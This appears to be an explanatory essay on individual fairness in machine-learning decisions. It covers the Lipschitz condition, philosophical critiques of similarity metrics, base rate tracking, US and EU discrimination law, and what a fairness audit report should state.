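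Dwork and colleagues note that one philosophy behind affirmative action is that a metric may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. To adjust for this, they propose looking for a new metric d′ that stays as close as possible to the original d while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. Distances within each group stay the same, except perhaps for rescaling. Any rule that meets the Lipschitz condition under d′ gives the groups similar approval rates, because the Earthmover distance limits the gap between those rates.

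The calculation cannot show that a disadvantage exists, or that it is worth 150 points rather than 50. That requires separate evidence, such as data on whether Black students admitted with 1250 points do as well as White students admitted with 1400.

The attribute-change test does not allow any such correction. A model fails whether its owner uses race to compensate for a disadvantage or to exclude people, so someone has to find out why it failed before calling it unfair. Fleisher makes the same criticism of Yurochkin and colleagues' training method, which requires a model to ignore differences in protected attributes.

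In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian separate the traits that ought to matter, such as academic potential, from the recorded features, such as a test score. A tester has only the recorded features and cannot tell from them alone whether they reflect the traits equally well in every group. If they do, comparing records is reasonable. If they understate one group's potential, two people with identical records may have different potential, and a model that gives identical records the same result can treat equally able people differently.

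*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses an employer whose model favours men when choosing whom to interview. After the employer adjusts the model, a man who is no longer chosen points to women with very similar qualifications who were. Binns argues that the apparent conflict comes from unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness, not from a clash between two principles of fairness.

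If the women's recorded qualifications understate their ability, for example, the man was not actually similar to them, and a better metric would not count the pair as a violation. If the records are accurate and the employer only wants the most able candidates, the case for the adjustment is weaker.

Binns also questions how individual the condition is. Some legal thinkers hold that justice requires judging each person as a unique case. A model that passes still generalises, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. In that sense, individual fairness is a special case of group fairness.

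Measurements still show conflicts between the two kinds of fairness, for example on COMPAS, but this argument gives a tester who finds one a reason to check whether the metric suits the decision.

### The moral judgements in the metric

Fleisher compares the university that adds points with a second one to show that the condition can't define fairness by itself. The second university's model learned from past admissions decisions to prefer White applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. Both models use race, and each would pass under a suitably chosen metric. The idea of similarity doesn't distinguish the two cases, so someone must first judge which use of race is fair.

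The principle "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone decides which cases are alike. Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness. Fleisher concludes that defining fairness by similarity is circular.

The best reply to the charge of circularity, which Fleisher calls promising, is that a metric collects moral judgements and the condition then applies them consistently. People may agree that postcode should not affect a loan without knowing that a lender's model gives chances of 0.62 and 0.41 to two applicants who differ only in postcode. A test can find that pair, so people learn something new about the model from a judgement they already held. This makes the test useful, but the definition is still just as circular. The reply also supports the demand of Dwork and colleagues for a public metric, since people who reject the judgement can then see why they should reject the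 test's verdict.

The people who supply the judgements may share a bias, and averaging many answers cancels random errors but not a bias that most of the judges share. If judges overstate the distance between Black and White defendants by 0.10 on average, a panel of 1,000 will still overstate it by about 0.10, and the test will miss outcome gaps that it should report. Fleisher suggests adding group measures because they can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate. Computing the Earthmover distance between the groups before the audit helps in the same way, since inflated distances tend to increase it. Neither check shows whether a large distance reflects prejudice or a relevant difference.

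Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers replacing the judges with a second algorithm, which would base the metric on whichever features best predict the outcome. Someone would then have to check that this algorithm is fair. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Several algorithms may also predict equally well from different features, in which case accuracy is no reason to prefer one metric to another.

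Dwork and colleagues raise the possibility of letting users help define the metric. Eva objects that a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias. It would be strange to call the model fair to that person because of their own optimism.

Eva concludes that the condition needs a principled general procedure for choosing metrics but lacks one. A single audit needs only a metric that people can defend for one task, and where they disagree, the tester can use several. A pair that violates the condition under every seriously proposed metric is strong evidence of unfairness, while a violation under only one shows that the choice of metric changes the result for that pair.

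### Values that do not fit on one scale

Fleisher's last argument is that some tasks have no accurate metric. Suppose an admissions committee is comparing Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot decide between them. It then learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320, but it still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have decided the choice in Claire's favor.

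Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire with her first score and C⁺ Claire with her second. Fleisher represents the committee's views as

d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺), and d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C).

The two equations imply that d(A, C⁺) equals d(A, C), which contradicts the inequality, so no set of numbers can meet all three requirements. According to Fleisher, this happens because the committee values both community and intellectual achievement and has no common measure for them.

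The equations depend on the assumption that if a committee cannot choose between two applicants, both are equally far from the ideal. A defender of metrics can deny this, because the committee ranks applicants while a metric measures how alike they are. Dwork and colleagues note that a credit score looks like a measure of quality, but that a metric covering several attributes is not clearly one. The defender still has to say how far volunteering is from winning science prizes, and any exact number may be arbitrary.

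A tester can instead use a range of distances. If reviewers would accept any distance from 0.1 to 0.4 between Bridget and Claire, an outcome gap of 0.5 is a violation at every distance in the range. A gap of 0.2 is a violation at only some of them, so it should count as undecided. Fleisher suggests ranking pairs by similarity without numbers, but acknowledges that this would constrain a model less. The attribute-change test avoids the problem because it never compares a volunteer with a prizewinner.

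### Comparing base rates instead

Eva proposes applying the idea of similar treatment to groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The difference in scores therefore can't be larger than the difference in base rates, which is a version of the Lipschitz condition with groups in place of people. It also can't be smaller, so a model can't treat different groups too much alike. The original Lipschitz condition sets no such minimum.

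Suppose the default rate is 30 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. Average risk scores of 0.40 and 0.30 pass, because the scores and the default rates both differ by 10 percentage points. Average scores of 0.45 and 0.30 fail, because they differ by 15 points.

Eva mainly argues that groups have statistics that provide a natural measure of similarity, while individuals do not. Comparing base rates doesn't require a panel of judges or a second algorithm, but someone must still choose the groups and the outcome. If the outcome is rearrest, the base rates partly reflect where the police make arrests. Eva responds that such criteria assess the predictions, not the process that produced the data or the decisions that people base on the predictions.

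Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and the choice reverses both verdicts in this example. The base rates have a ratio of 1.5, so scores of 0.45 and 0.30 pass on ratios and scores of 0.40 and 0.30 fail. The scores of 0.40 and 0.30, which pass on differences, overstate everyone's risk by 10 points on average, so base rate tracking can miss Fleisher's inflated reoffending score too.

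Eva then compares how the two criteria handle the discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Each criterion detects explicit discrimination and redlining only if it counts the groups, or their members, as similar. The Lipschitz condition has an advantage when a firm deliberately favours the wrong members of a group. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified applicant and a poorly qualified one from the same group, the group's average doesn't change, so base rate tracking misses the swap. The Lipschitz condition would detect it with a suitable similarity metric, but Eva calls this a Pyrrhic victory because nobody has a principled way to choose the metric.

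Eva adds that other group measures, such as error rates, would detect the swaps if the lender made many of them. But a single swap among 10,000 applicants would barely change any group's rates, and the well-qualified applicant would still have a good complaint. Eva also cites a proof that base rate tracking is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates except in trivial cases, so a tester generally cannot require all three. Group measures can therefore detect much of the widespread discrimination that motivated the Lipschitz condition, but they are a poor substitute for it when one person has a complaint.

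### What a violating pair shows in law

Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, whatever happens to everyone else, while adding or removing one person can change whether a dataset satisfies statistical parity. This gives a violating pair an advantage as evidence, but the condition does not identify which of the two people the model mistreated. A plaintiff has to show harm, so a tester should state which outcome is worse and who received it.

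In US employment law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A pair that fails the attribute-change test is direct evidence that the trait affected the model's output. An employer can't justify such treatment by showing that the groups really do differ on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the law protects individuals.

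A violating pair generated by a search tool does not identify a real person who was harmed. To use the test in a claim, an applicant would need their own record, the altered copy, the version of the model in use at the time, and evidence that the employer relied on its result. Some violations of the Lipschitz condition also involve no protected trait. For example, two White men of the same age with almost identical applications can form a violating pair, but discrimination law would usually offer neither of them a remedy.

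Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A single pair doesn't show how the practice affects a whole group, and the absence of violating pairs is no defence. The lender described earlier had no violating pairs, yet it approved 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority. An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but it did not change the statute that lets workers bring such claims.

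US law also limits the corrections that a metric might permit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Model A in the SAT example could pass under the adjusted metric and still be unlawful.

EU law defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, such as the one the attribute-change test provides. A court still decides whether the situations are comparable and need not accept the tester's metric. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that none occurred, so a well-documented pair could help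 the claimant.

Indirect discrimination in EU law resembles disparate impact. It covers a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A pair that differs only in a proxy such as postcode can help identify the rule, but the claimant must also show that the rule disadvantages the group.

The rules that New York City adopted in 2023 for automated hiring tools require only group figures. An independent audit must report selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity, along with the ratios between groups. The rules set no pass mark, and a company can complete the audit without comparing any similar applicants. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but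 it does not prescribe a fairness measure.

### What practitioners report

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in June and July 2024 with 22 people at a large South American software company about how they test for bias. Their methods were mostly improvised. Data scientists ran a model, looked at the results, adjusted the model and tried again, while professional testers had a limited role.

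Some of this work resembles a test of similar pairs. For example, one participant described changing people's shirts, positions and hand features in images. But participants mainly named accuracy, precision and recall as their measures, which show how often a model is right but not whether it treats similar people alike. None of the practices in the published account uses a similarity metric.

Participants blamed a lack of time, suitable data, specialised tools and expertise. Several said that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias properly. Some also said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data.

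The study covers one company and four projects: sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. None of them concerned loans, hiring or bail. A bank with a compliance department may work differently. Still, the complaint about tools fits the earlier finding that few research tools are easy to get working.

### When a verdict lapses

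An audit's verdict applies to one version of a model. Ajarra and Basu note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) that a thorough audit can take several months, during which the owner may want to retrain the model or replace it with a different kind. An earlier approach required the owner to keep the model's predictions fixed on the audited records. But fixing the predictions on enough records to guarantee the result would prevent almost any real change to the model.

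Ajarra and Basu instead ask the owner which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the audited property. Their main results concern statistical parity, and an update that preserves parity can change how the model treats every pair of individuals. If a bank approves 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the updated model can approve a different 40 percent of each group without changing either rate.

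Other changes affect individual results in different ways, as the table shows.

| Change | Known violating pairs | Estimated failure rate | Proof for the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Run them again | Lapses | Lapses |
| New cut-off, same scores | Scores stand, check the decisions again | Stands for scores only | Stands for scores only |
| Different applicants, same model | Stand | Lapses | Stands for applicants inside the domain |
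| Revised metric | Check them against the new distances | Lapses | Stands if no distance has become smaller |

Rerunning known pairs takes little compute, so the model's owner can do it after every update. Even if the old violations have gone, the owner still has to search for new ones.

### What an audit report must state

Readers can judge a test result only if they know what the testers compared and how thoroughly they searched for violations. The test report should cover at least the following points.

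| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Metric | The formula, the columns it ignores or discounts, who chose it, and their reasons |
| Domain | The records that the test allowed, how the tester drew them, and any rules that excluded impossible people |
| Tolerance | How far outcomes may differ, the measure of that difference, and when the tester set the limit |
| Access | The model's version and dates, and whether the tester saw decisions, scores or gradients |
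| Method | Sampling, search, a statistical test or proof, with software versions and settings |
| Budget | Queries, running time, number of runs and starting points, and the reason for stopping |
| Not searched | Untested attributes and proxies, undecided parts of the domain, and human steps before or after the model |

The results should include the number of records tested, an interval for any failure rate, and the violating pairs, with personal details removed. The same report should also give approval rates by group and compare the scores with real outcomes.

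For example, an auditor might report that changing only the recorded sex of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants from last year never moved a lender's score by more than the tolerance of 0.02. At 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 0.1 percent of such applicants would fail. A separate search of 500,000 queries found 12 failing records, all describing self-employed people under 25. The auditor would add that the test did not cover proxies for sex or the staff who review refusals, and that the results apply only to the model version in use that June.
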